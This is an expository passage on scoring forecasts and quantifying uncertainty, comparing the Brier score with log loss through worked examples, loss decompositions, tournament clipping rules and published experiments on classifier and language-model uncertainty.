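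Entropy is harder to estimate for rare events. If a group's Shannon entropy is about 0.01 bits, an estimate with an error of 0.1 is useless, and adding a constant of 0.055 would add several times the entropy itself.

### The snapshot experiment

Ahdritz and colleagues tested their procedure on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and deer, with at least 50 people's labels for each. They trained an ordinary image classifier on other photographs, then used half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate it with snapshots and half to test it. They grouped images by the predicted class and the model's confidence in it. The error below is the average gap between the estimated and actual aleatoric uncertainty of an image's group:

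| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 label per image | 0.501 |
| 2 labels | 0.307 |
| 5 labels | 0.158 |
| 10 labels | 0.088 |
| 50 labels | 0.026 |
| Eight separately trained models, no snapshots | 0.308 |

The extra labels improved the uncertainty estimates but left accuracy at about 91% for all the snapshot models.

The experiment measured Shannon entropy, although the paper recommends Brier entropy. It used the plug-in estimate, averaging the entropies of the raw snapshots, so much of the improvement probably comes from the plug-in bias shrinking as labels are added. With 5, 10 and 50 labels, the error was 51%, 29% and 8% of its value with two labels. For a yes-or-no label with p = 0.1, the bias would fall to 53%, 29% and 5% of its value with two labels. The comparison is rough because the photographs have ten classes and vary in difficulty.

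A second experiment, on photographs of facial expressions, supports this reading. Labelers disagreed more on these images, with a mean entropy of 0.6 nats. A single label shows no disagreement, so its plug-in entropy is always zero. The error with one label should therefore be close to the mean entropy, and it was 0.615.

The paper concludes that using more than two labels brings a significant benefit. That is true of plug-in Shannon entropy, but the results don't show whether Brier entropy would benefit in the same way. With only two labels, doubling the disagreement rate removes the bias from the Brier entropy estimate, so extra labels would reduce only the noise.

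Some of the published figures for CIFAR-10H also look wrong. The paper reports a mean entropy of 0.17 for the human labels, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Entropy over ten classes is at most 3.32 bits, so with a mean of 0.17 the standard deviation can be at most about 0.73. The mean is also hard to reconcile with the two-label error of 0.307. The two-label estimate averages between zero and the true entropy, so its error should not exceed the true entropy.

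*ProbabilityBench* (2026) separates the two sources of error by using data with known true probabilities. In its credit-risk test with pairs of labels, the calibrated predictor was 0.017 away from the true distribution of pairs, but 0.144 away from the true spread of probabilities. The true distribution of pairs was 0.145 away from that spread. Almost all of the error therefore came from treating the label shares in a pair, which can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, as probabilities.

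### Scoring a language model from its samples

The same method works when the repeated draws come from a model instead of from people. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that generates several tokens at a time and doesn't calculate the probability of its output, so nobody can compute its log loss or perplexity directly. The paper instead uses BrierLM, a measure that needs only samples.

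To score one prediction, a program draws two samples from the model and compares them with the real text. It adds 1 for each sample that matches the real token and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other. The result is 1 if either sample is right, −1 if both give the same wrong token, and 0 if they give different wrong tokens. If the model's probability for token x is P(x) and the real token is y, the average result is

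2P(y) − Σ P(x)²,

which is 1 minus the summed Brier score. The last term is the chance that two samples agree, as in the formula for doctors' readings.

No fixed number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of log loss, because −ln P(y) is not a polynomial in the model's probabilities. In principle, a program could use Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann's method, drawing samples until one matched the real token and converting the number of draws into an unbiased estimate. But if the model gave that token a probability of one in a million, this would take a million draws on average.

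BrierLM applies the two-sample score to single tokens and to runs of two, three and four tokens, treating each run as one outcome. It then takes the geometric mean of the four averages and multiplies by 100. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to conventional language models, whose log loss they could calculate. Across several models and stages of training, the correlation between BrierLM and log loss was −0.966, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.991. The correlations are negative because better models have higher BrierLM and lower log loss. Both measures improve greatly as a model trains, which by itself produces a strong correlation, so these figures don't show how often the two would agree about fully trained models of similar quality.

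## Scoring forecasts: calibration and rankings

Most events that people forecast happen only once, so a forecaster's record consists of many different events with one outcome each. Tournaments usually rank people by their average loss across these events. That average combines the forecaster's calibration with their resolution (how well their forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't) and the uncertainty of the events themselves. Log loss and the Brier score combine these three differently.

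### Three parts of an average loss

Sort the record by stated probability, so that all forecasts of 0.7 form one group, all forecasts of 0.8 another, and so on. In group k, let qₖ be the forecast and fₖ the share of events that happened. The average loss in the group is

G(fₖ) + D(fₖ‖qₖ).

This is the earlier split into entropy and divergence, with the observed frequency fₖ in place of the true probability. The split is exact because the group's average loss is the sum of the two possible losses weighted by fₖ and 1 − fₖ.

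Now let f be the share of events that happened over the whole record. The equation that separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty works for any collection of probabilities, including these frequencies, so the mean of G(fₖ) equals G(f) minus the mean of D(fₖ‖f). Putting the two together gives

average loss = G(f) − mean of D(fₖ‖f) + mean of D(fₖ‖qₖ),

where each group counts in proportion to its number of forecasts. The three terms are:

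- uncertainty, the loss of someone who gives the overall frequency every time;
- resolution, which is large when the forecaster's groups have very different frequencies;
- calibration error, the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened.

For the Brier score, the terms are f(1 − f), the mean of (fₖ − f)², and the mean of (qₖ − fₖ)². Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973, and MacKay derives it by expanding the squares. For log loss, the first term is Shannon entropy and the other two are average Kullback–Leibler divergences.

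The formula quantifies Brier's point that calibration is not enough. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly forecasts a 100% or 0% chance of rain each day, and the other always forecasts 50%. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

A poorly calibrated forecaster can also score well. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Carol forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain every day. Dan forecasts 0.7 on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. He forecasts 0.3 on the other 50, and it rains on 5 of them.

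| Forecaster and loss | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol, Brier | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Dan, Brier | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.130 |
| Carol, log (nats) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Dan, log (nats) | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.116 | 0.441 |

Dan's forecasts are much too cautious, but he still wins easily under both losses because he can tell wet days from dry ones. If he forecast 0.9 and 0.1 instead, his Brier score would fall to 0.09 and his log loss to 0.325.

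The split is harder to use on real records. If a forecaster never uses the same number twice, every group contains one event and every fₖ is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and the entire loss counts as calibration error. Analysts avoid this by merging similar forecasts into bins, but the formula then applies to the rounded forecasts, not the originals. Bins with few forecasts also exaggerate calibration error. If someone forecasts 0.7 for ten events that each have a true probability of 0.7, the expected calibration error is 0.021 on the Brier scale from chance alone.

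### Two forecasters and three misses

Suppose 97 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A said 0.9999 every time and forecaster B said 0.85 every time.

| Forecaster and loss | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Brier | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 |
| B, Brier | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0435 |
| A, log (nats) | 0.135 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.276 |
| B, log (nats) | 0.135 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.215 |

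A has the better Brier score and B has the better log loss. Each gave every event the same probability, so both have zero resolution. They forecast the same events, so under either score the uncertainty term is the same for both. The two scores rank them differently only because they measure calibration error differently.

A was 3 percentage points too high and B was 12 points too low, so A is closer by squared distance. But A put the chance of a miss at one in 10,000, when misses were 300 times as common, while B put it at 15%, which was five times too high. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is sensitive to these ratios, and by that measure A's error is larger.

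Either result could have been different, because when two forecasters each repeat a single number, their ranking depends only on how many events failed to happen. A has the lower Brier score with up to seven misses in 100, but the lower log loss only with up to two, so the two losses disagree when there are three to seven misses. If every event had a probability of 0.97, A would win under both losses about 42% of the time (two or fewer misses), and B would win under both about 1% of the time (eight or more).

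### Misreadings of the Brier score

In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Linard Hoessly lists five mistaken beliefs about the score that turn up in clinical research. Some of the simulations use risks of osteoporosis and smoking estimated from a US health survey, and treat those estimates as the truth. The five beliefs are:

- A perfect model scores 0. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median score of 0.168, because the true risks were not all 0 or 1. A score of exactly 0 would more likely point to a mistake in the data.
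- The model with the lower score is better. Osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, far below that of the perfect smoking forecasts. Only 7% of people had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked.
- A low score indicates good calibration.
- A score near f(1 − f) shows that a model is useless. Perfect forecasts of osteoporosis beat that baseline by only about 0.011.
- A reasonable model can't score worse than f(1 − f). With 300 patients whose true risks ranged evenly from 0 to 20%, perfect forecasts did so in 6% of simulations.

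The corrections also apply to log loss, with Shannon entropy in place of f(1 − f). The last one is a practical concern, since Hoessly cites a review in which a quarter of clinical prediction models had samples of about 350 patients or fewer.

In one simulation, forecasts that differed in calibration had the same median Brier score. The true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every forecast raised this to 0.176, and so did adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. The forecasts in the first case are miscalibrated. In the second, the errors cancel for any stated probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so events given 60% still happen about 60% of the time. Murphy's split would attribute the extra 0.01 almost entirely to calibration error in the first case and mostly to lost resolution in the second.

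### The same forecasts under different losses

Researchers who rescore real forecasts often find that the choice of loss hardly matters. Bickel used five years of midterm exams from a graduate course at Stanford, with 1,030 students. Each exam had 15 questions, and students gave a probability to each of four options. Their marks depended on log loss. When Bickel recalculated the total marks with the Brier score, the rank correlation with the original marks was 0.991.

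The two scores agreed less closely on individual questions, with correlations from 0.906 to 0.999. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class under the Brier score. These reversals occur because the Brier score depends on how students divide probability among the three wrong options, so they can't occur on a single yes-or-no question. Rankings by total score over several yes-or-no questions can still differ, as they do for A and B.

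The exam may also overstate the agreement. Students who know their marks depend on log loss have a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero, and without such forecasts the two losses behave more alike. Older experiments by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, which Bickel reanalyzed, are consistent with this. In one, 30 people forecast the weather and received feedback based on the quadratic score. The correlation between their Brier and log rankings was 0.876, and one person's rank differed by 11 places between the two.

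*Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) reports a much sharper disagreement between the two scores. The data came from a website where volunteers forecast world events. Because volunteers chose their own questions, the largest set usable for a direct comparison was ten forecasters who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The rank correlation between Brier score and log loss was only 0.15. The person ranked third by Brier score came last by log loss because they had made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The person with the best log loss ranked fourth by Brier score.

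With only ten people, one unusual forecaster has a large influence on the correlation. Leaving out the one who fell from third to last raises it to 0.38. That is still low, and four others moved at least four places, but 21 questions are too few to show who was better.

Merkle and Steyvers then looked at a larger group of 624 people and asked how many of them did worse than the crowd's average forecast. They varied the loss by changing its weight on decision thresholds, using weights of the form

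w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale. The average forecast beat 519 of the 624 people under the Brier score. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which puts most of the weight on low thresholds, it beat only 333. The questions were worded so that "yes" usually meant a change in the status quo. The average forecast was good at predicting no change but did badly when a change came, and the loss weighted toward low thresholds penalizes that mistake heavily.

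Their conclusion that results vary greatly between proper losses depends mostly on these unequal weights. Whenever α equaled β, as it does for both log loss and the Brier score, the average forecast beat slightly more than 80% of people. Weighting misses and false alarms differently affected this percentage far more than the choice between log loss and the Brier score.

The two scores also agree in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), which compared the website FiveThirtyEight and other forecasters with Las Vegas betting odds. None outperformed the odds on either the Brier score or a rescaled version of log loss.

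### How many forecasts a ranking needs

In small samples, any of these rankings depends partly on luck. MacKay considers events with a true probability of 0.5 and a forecaster who is 10 percentage points off. On each question, this forecaster's Brier score is expected to be 0.01 worse than that of someone who knows the true probability, while the typical random variation is 0.1. The worse forecaster will still be ahead about 16% of the time after 100 questions and 2% of the time after 400. The numbers are almost the same under log loss, because the two losses are similar near even odds.

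In practice, the true probabilities are unknown, but MacKay gives a limit that doesn't require them. If two forecasters' predictions typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, a gap of more than 0.02 is therefore unlikely to be luck. For comparison, MacKay won his university department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002.

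In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) tested which loss identifies the better forecaster in the fewest matches. He converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. For each simulated match, he picked one of these sets of probabilities at random, treated it as the truth and used it to generate a result. A perfect forecaster gave the true probabilities, while a rival gave a set from another match that differed by an average of at most 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 per outcome. Wheatcroft then counted how often the perfect forecaster had the better score under each loss after a given number of matches.

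Log loss ranked the correct forecast above its rival more often than the Brier score did at all four levels of difference between the forecasts, and the ranked probability score did no better than either. The advantage of log loss was clearest when the rival was nearly right and the record was long. An earlier experiment with five invented pairs of forecasts gave a similar result. In one pair, the rival sometimes gives a home win a probability of 100% when a draw has a 10% chance. A single draw in such a match gives the rival an infinite log loss, which it can never recover from, but 20 home wins are enough to offset the draw under the Brier score.

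Much of this advantage follows from the design. The difference between two forecasters' total log losses is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are under one set of forecasts than under the other. If exactly one forecaster is right, and each is equally likely to be, choosing the one with the higher likelihood minimizes the chance of a mistake. This follows from a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. So no other loss could have beaten log loss in the experiment with invented pairs, apart from the handling of ties.

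The Brier score loses efficiency when a record mixes different kinds of question. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probabilities and is compared with a rival. Half the events have a true probability of 0.5, which the rival puts at 0.6, and half have a true probability of 0.01, which the rival puts at 0.05. Reducing the rival's chance of being ahead to 2% takes about 300 questions under log loss and about 600 under the Brier score. Nearly all the variation in Brier score comes from the even-odds questions, so the questions about rare events have little influence on the result.

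The theorem doesn't apply when both forecasters are wrong, as they always are in practice. Wheatcroft acknowledges this and leaves open which imperfect forecasts each loss favors. If the true probability is 0.97 each time, B will eventually have a lower log loss than A but a higher Brier score, and each ranking will be correct by the standard of the score that produced it.

### The weak signal from rare events

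Jewson argued in *The problem with the Brier score* that the score can favor the forecast that seems intuitively worse. Hoessly gives an example in which an event has a 10% probability and two models forecast 0% and 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the model that rules out the event ranks first.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) use a more extreme example in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, with a true probability of 0.001. This is comparable to an estimate for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, but its expected log loss is infinite. They suggest choosing the scoring rule to suit the task, since overconfident forecasts in an alarm system could lead to deaths.

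The size of the differences is as much of a problem as their direction. If 100 events each have a 1% risk, a forecaster who always says 0 has an expected total Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who always says 1%. Being 10 points off on a single even-odds question adds the same expected penalty. In a tournament that mixes the two kinds of question, participants have almost no reason to work on the ones about rare events.

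Even when every event in a record is rare, the Brier score needs more forecasts than log loss to reveal the error of a forecaster who always says "never". Suppose 3,000 events each have a probability of 0.001. A forecaster who says 0 gets a better Brier score than one who gives the true probability about 20% of the time. Under log loss this happens about 5% of the time, when none of the events occurs. The advantage of log loss depends on the mistake. If the rival says 0.002 instead of 0, the rival scores better about 18% of the time under either loss. Two or three more events than expected are enough to produce this wrong ranking, and no proper loss can make up for the limited information in the record.

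Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasts' average scores, and declaring no winner if the interval includes zero. They also found that a betting-style score seismologists had used to rank models is not proper in general. That flaw matters more than any difference between log loss and the Brier score.

### Tournament rules and clipping

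Tournaments use different losses. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive to forecasts below 10% and above 90%, and because forecasting consequential, unlikely events is one of its main goals. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, as does ForecastBench, which compares language models with people on real events. The project described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) averaged each question's Brier score over every day the question was open.

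Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main scores, and unlike with a loss, higher values are better. The Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% therefore scores 0, and complete certainty in the correct outcome would score 100. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question.

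Comparing people on the same question avoids one of the mistakes on Hoessly's list, since nobody gains by choosing easy questions. A scoring system still needs a rule for missing forecasts. Metaculus gives a score of 0 for the time before someone's first forecast. The hybrid project instead gave latecomers the median score of the other forecasters in their group for the days they missed.

Prizes can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs even when the score is proper. MacKay warns that in a winner-takes-all contest, people just behind the leader have a reason to exaggerate, because only a lucky gamble will help them. When he was once in the lead near the end, he made his forecasts more cautious than his beliefs to protect his position. Metaculus divides prize money among people with positive total Peer scores, in proportion to the square of each person's score. It calls this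 method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. With few questions, squaring would reward risk-taking.

Metaculus also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which restricts Baseline scores to between −897 and +99.9. Limits like these are a practical response to the argument over infinite penalties, but they can decide who wins. Here are the log losses of A and B again, after clipping to various ranges:

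| Permitted range | A's log loss (nats) | B's log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.276 | 0.215 |
| 0.0005 to 0.9995 | 0.229 | 0.215 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.148 | 0.215 |

The ranking reverses at a limit of about 0.0008. Under the Metaculus limit, A would win with an average Baseline score of about 70 against B's 69. That limit reduces A's log loss on each of its three misses from 9.2 nats to 6.9 without making any forecast more accurate. A's Brier score falls only from 0.0300 to 0.0295, even at the tightest limit in the table.

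The effect is larger for forecasters who say exactly 0 or 1, because the limit then sets their entire penalty. Someone who said 1 for all 100 events would have a log loss of 0.208 with a limit of 0.001, but 1.04 with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the kind of value programmers choose only to avoid an error message. Two analysts could therefore report very different log losses for the same forecasts. Anyone who publishes a ranking by log loss should state the limit and check whether the order changes under a different one.

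Clipping also removes some of the sensitivity that Metaculus wanted for unlikely events. With a limit of 0.1%, someone who knows that a risk is one in a million gets the same score as someone who thinks it is one in a thousand.

### When the true probabilities are unknown

Apart from luck, a forecaster's average loss is the mean entropy of the true probabilities plus the mean divergence of the forecasts from them. A forecaster's record shows only the sum, so an average Brier score of 0.15 could come from someone who knew every true probability or from someone who missed information that would have made every event predictable.

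The uncertainty term in the three-part split depends only on the overall frequency, so it doesn't settle this. As with the two groups of X-ray scans, the record of A and B would look the same whether every event had a probability of 0.97 or 97 events were certain to happen and three certain not to.

Scores provide two kinds of information about the true probabilities. First, no forecaster can have an expected loss below the mean entropy, so a low average loss over a long record puts an upper limit on how unpredictable the events were. Second, when two people forecast the same events, the entropy is the same for both and cancels when one average loss is subtracted from the other. The difference estimates how much closer one forecaster is to the true probabilities, as measured by the chosen divergence, but not how close either one is.

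Simulated worlds allow close estimates of true probabilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games and a disease model up to a certain point, asked 24 language models what would happen next, and then replayed each world 1,000 times from that point. The share of replays in which an event occurred gave an estimate of its true probability, so the researchers could calculate each forecast's divergence directly. They used (p − q)² for events with probabilities between 5% and 95% and Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, for rarer ones.

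A single average score could have hidden the models' weakness on rare events. In a city-building game, 23 of the 24 models did better on the mid-range questions than a constant forecast of 0.5. On 940 questions about rare events, whose average probability was 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None beat a constant forecast of 5%, although that comparison is slightly unfair because the constant relies on knowing that every event in the set was rare.

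In a strategy game, the models that gave low probabilities to everything did best on rare events, but this hurt them on the mid-range questions. A combined ranking would therefore depend on how many questions of each kind were included. Organizers of real tournaments can't separate the two kinds so cleanly, because nobody knows in advance which events are truly rare. Selecting the surprising events afterward would be worse. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 result that scoring only the extreme events that occurred rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk.

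Across all 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the city game, the choice of loss made little difference to the overall pattern. Forecasting skill correlated with a general index of the models' capabilities at 0.80 when the team used Kullback–Leibler divergence and at 0.82 when it used the Brier version. Some of the measured error may be unavoidable, because the replays start from the complete state of the game while the models see only a written report. A model could therefore make the best possible use of the report and still miss the true probability.

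## Experiments on classifiers' uncertainty

Researchers can rerun a simulation 1,000 times to see how often an event occurs, but they can't do this for a photograph. People who study image classifiers therefore often run several models, called an ensemble, on the same input and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the true probabilities are uncertain.

### From an ensemble to three numbers

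The uncertainty in an ensemble's predictions splits into two parts, in the same way as for the true probabilities of a group of X-ray scans. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, which is mutual information for log loss and variance for the Brier score.

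Zero-one loss, or misclassification error, can be split in the same way. The total uncertainty is the chance that the class favored by the models' average prediction is wrong. The epistemic part is how much that chance would fall, on average, if we knew which model was right. It is zero whenever all the models favor the same class.

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0 and 0.2, and two others give 0.4 and 0.6. Both pairs have a variance of 0.01, which is 0.04 on the scaled Brier curve:

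| Loss | Answers | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0 and 0.2 | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Scaled Brier | 0 and 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Scaled Brier | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Zero-one | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Zero-one | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first pair has nearly four times the mutual information of the second, because Shannon entropy is more sharply curved near 0. Zero-one loss ranks the pairs in the opposite order, because the models in the first pair both predict that the event won't happen, while those in the second disagree about which outcome is more likely.

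If the second pair's answers move apart to 0.35 and 0.65, its variance rises to 0.0225, but its mutual information is still only 0.066 bits. The second pair is now more uncertain by the Brier measure and the first by the log measure, the same kind of reversal as with the two groups of X-ray scans.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, Shannon entropy and Brier entropy can also rank predictions differently by total uncertainty. Suppose a bird classifier gives two species a probability of 0.5 each for one photograph. For another, it gives one species a probability of 0.72 and ten others 0.028 each. The second prediction has higher Shannon entropy but lower Brier entropy than the first.

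| Measure of total uncertainty | Two species at 0.5 | One at 0.72, ten at 0.028 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 1 | 1.79 |
| Brier entropy, summed over classes | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.28 |

Shannon entropy is higher for the second photograph because the log loss would be 5.2 bits if any one of the unlikely species turned out to be correct. Brier entropy is the probability that two independent draws from the forecast give different species, and ten small probabilities add little to it. If an expert has time to check only one photograph, choosing by Shannon entropy would mean checking the second, although the program is much more likely to be wrong about the first.

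### Declining to answer

Choosing which photographs to send to an expert is an example of selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its uncertainty is high. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the uncertainty measure should match the loss used to judge the answers the model does give.

Their argument starts from a common way of scoring a model that can decline inputs. An analyst calculates the average loss on the remaining answers after the model declines 10%, 20%, and so on of the inputs, then averages the results over all these levels. With three inputs, the loss on the last one declined counts when the model answers one, two or three inputs, so its weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. The input declined before it has a weight of 1/2 + 1/3, and the first one declined has a weight of 1/3. The score is therefore lowest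 when the inputs with the smallest expected losses get the largest weights, which means declining the input with the highest expected loss first. When calculated with the ensemble's own probabilities, this expected loss is the total uncertainty under the chosen loss.

Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Theirs had 20 shallow trees and predicted the type of forest on a plot of land from map data. The table gives the average loss over all levels of declining, with the standard deviation over three runs:

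| Loss used to judge the answers | Log measure | Brier measure | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.916 ± 0.021 | 0.915 ± 0.018 | 0.942 ± 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.368 ± 0.008 | 0.358 ± 0.005 | 0.356 ± 0.005 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.234 ± 0.003 | 0.217 ± 0.003 | 0.204 ± 0.004 |

They conclude that the experiment confirms the theory, but the matching measure does clearly better only for zero-one loss, where the average error rate is 20.4%, compared with 23.4% for the log measure. For each of the other two losses, a measure that doesn't match does very slightly better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are right, and those of a forest of 20 shallow trees may not be.

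The test was repeated on a set of poker hands. Across the two datasets and three losses, the Brier measure had a lower average loss than the log measure in all six comparisons, though by only 0.001 and 0.002 under log loss. These results slightly favor the Brier measure for someone who doesn't know how the answers will be judged.

The theorem also implies that a model should abstain from predicting based on total uncertainty, not on the aleatoric or epistemic part alone. In the forest test with zero-one measures, the average error rate was 20.4% using total uncertainty, 22.5% using the aleatoric part and 23.3% using the epistemic part.

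The choice of measure matters less when only two classes are plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave the two most likely classes 98.9% of the probability on average. Each prediction was therefore nearly a choice between two classes, and the three measures of total uncertainty produced similar results.

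### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will still label a photograph of a house number as an animal or a vehicle. High epistemic uncertainty should indicate that the image is unfamiliar. Hofman and colleagues measured how well it does this using AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

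They obtained varied predictions in three ways. One was to train five separate networks. The second, dropout, randomly switches off parts of a single network each time it answers. The third, a Laplace approximation, randomly shifts the weights in the last layer around their trained values. The log measure beat the Brier measure in all 23 comparisons, but its lead varied enormously:

| Familiar images | Source of varied predictions | Lead of log over Brier (AUROC) |
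|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Five networks | 0.004 to 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.005 to 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 0.009 to 0.013 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Dropout | 0.023 to 0.389 |
| ImageNet | Laplace | 0.038 to 0.079 |
| Food101 (101 classes) | Dropout | 0.184 to 0.188 |
| Food101 | Laplace | 0.002 to 0.004 |

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the log measure's AUROC ranged from 0.829 to 0.872 and was at most 0.013 higher than the Brier measure's. The gap was largest for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested with dropout on images of house numbers. There the log measure scored 0.969 and the Brier measure 0.580, only a little better than guessing.

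Hofman and colleagues suggest that the log measure does better because log loss penalizes overconfidence. The number of classes may also contribute. Suppose one model divides its probability evenly among 100 classes and another divides it evenly among 100 others. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two models that are each certain of a different class. But the variance, summed over the classes, is only 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the two certain models, because squaring shrinks small probabilities. Two models that disagree only mildly, giving one class 0.6 and 0.8 and a single other class the rest, have a larger variance of 0.02. A variance measure could therefore rate a very confusing image as less uncertain than an ordinary one, and this is more likely with 1,000 classes than with ten. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, since the gap nearly vanishes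 on Food101 when the Laplace method replaces dropout.

These comparisons are all between epistemic measures. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) also tested total and aleatoric measures, all based on log loss, with ensembles of ten networks. A total or aleatoric measure performed best in 15 of 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. Epistemic measures were better at detecting familiar photographs with moderate distortion, such as blur or noise, but not at the highest level of distortion.

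Epistemic measures are also more useful than total uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar images when the familiar ones are themselves hard to classify. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained 20 networks on ImageNet and tested whether Shannon-based measures could tell ordinary photographs from artistic renditions of similar objects. They hid part of each image and generated several possible completions. With small masks, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.862 and the epistemic part 0.856. When the masks covered the whole object in the ordinary photographs, the AUROC of total uncertainty fell to 0.487 because those photographs had become ambiguous too, while that of the epistemic part fell only to 0.640.

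### Choosing what to label next

Hofman and colleagues also ran active learning on six sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothing and medical scans. They started with 100 to 1,000 labels and added the same number in each of 50 rounds, choosing the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty and retraining the model each time. The zero-one measure led to the lowest error rates on all six sets.

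They explain that a label is most useful when plausible models disagree about the most likely class. If one model gives a digit a 70% chance of being a 3 and another gives it 95%, settling the disagreement wouldn't change the predicted digit. The log and Brier measures are both above zero in such cases, while the zero-one measure is zero. The test may favor the zero-one measure, however, because the team also judged the models by zero-one loss. The difference between 70% and 95% would matter in a project that needs accurate probabilities.

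Schweighofer and colleagues found less support for using epistemic measures. On handwritten digits, choosing examples at random beat every uncertainty measure until the program had about 100 labels, and after that total entropy did as well as mutual information. On pictures of clothing, all three epistemic measures they tried did worse than total entropy, and beyond about 1,500 labels they did slightly worse than random choice. Their program added only 5 or 15 labels per round, and they didn't test zero-one or Brier measures, so their results don't directly conflict with those of Hofman and colleagues. But Hofman and colleagues didn't show that the zero-one epistemic measure would beat total entropy.

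### Is mutual information the right measure of ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information, by then a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. They criticize the entropy-based measures, but most of their criticisms apply equally to the Brier versions.

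If a learner knows nothing about the probability of an event, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues think epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum in this case, but it is only 0.28 bits out of a total of 1 bit. It is highest for a learner who is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, and who surely knows more than the first learner.

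Switching to the Brier score doesn't solve the problem. The scaled variance is 0.33 for the first learner and 1 for the second. Any entropy that is zero when the outcome is certain gives the second learner the maximum value, because none of that learner's uncertainty is aleatoric.

The best defense of both measures is that they quantify how much learning the true probability would reduce expected loss. Hofman and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty this way. Both numbers are correct on this definition, although it differs from ignorance. After learning the true probability, the second learner would know the outcome, while the first might learn that the probability is 0.4 and be hardly better off.

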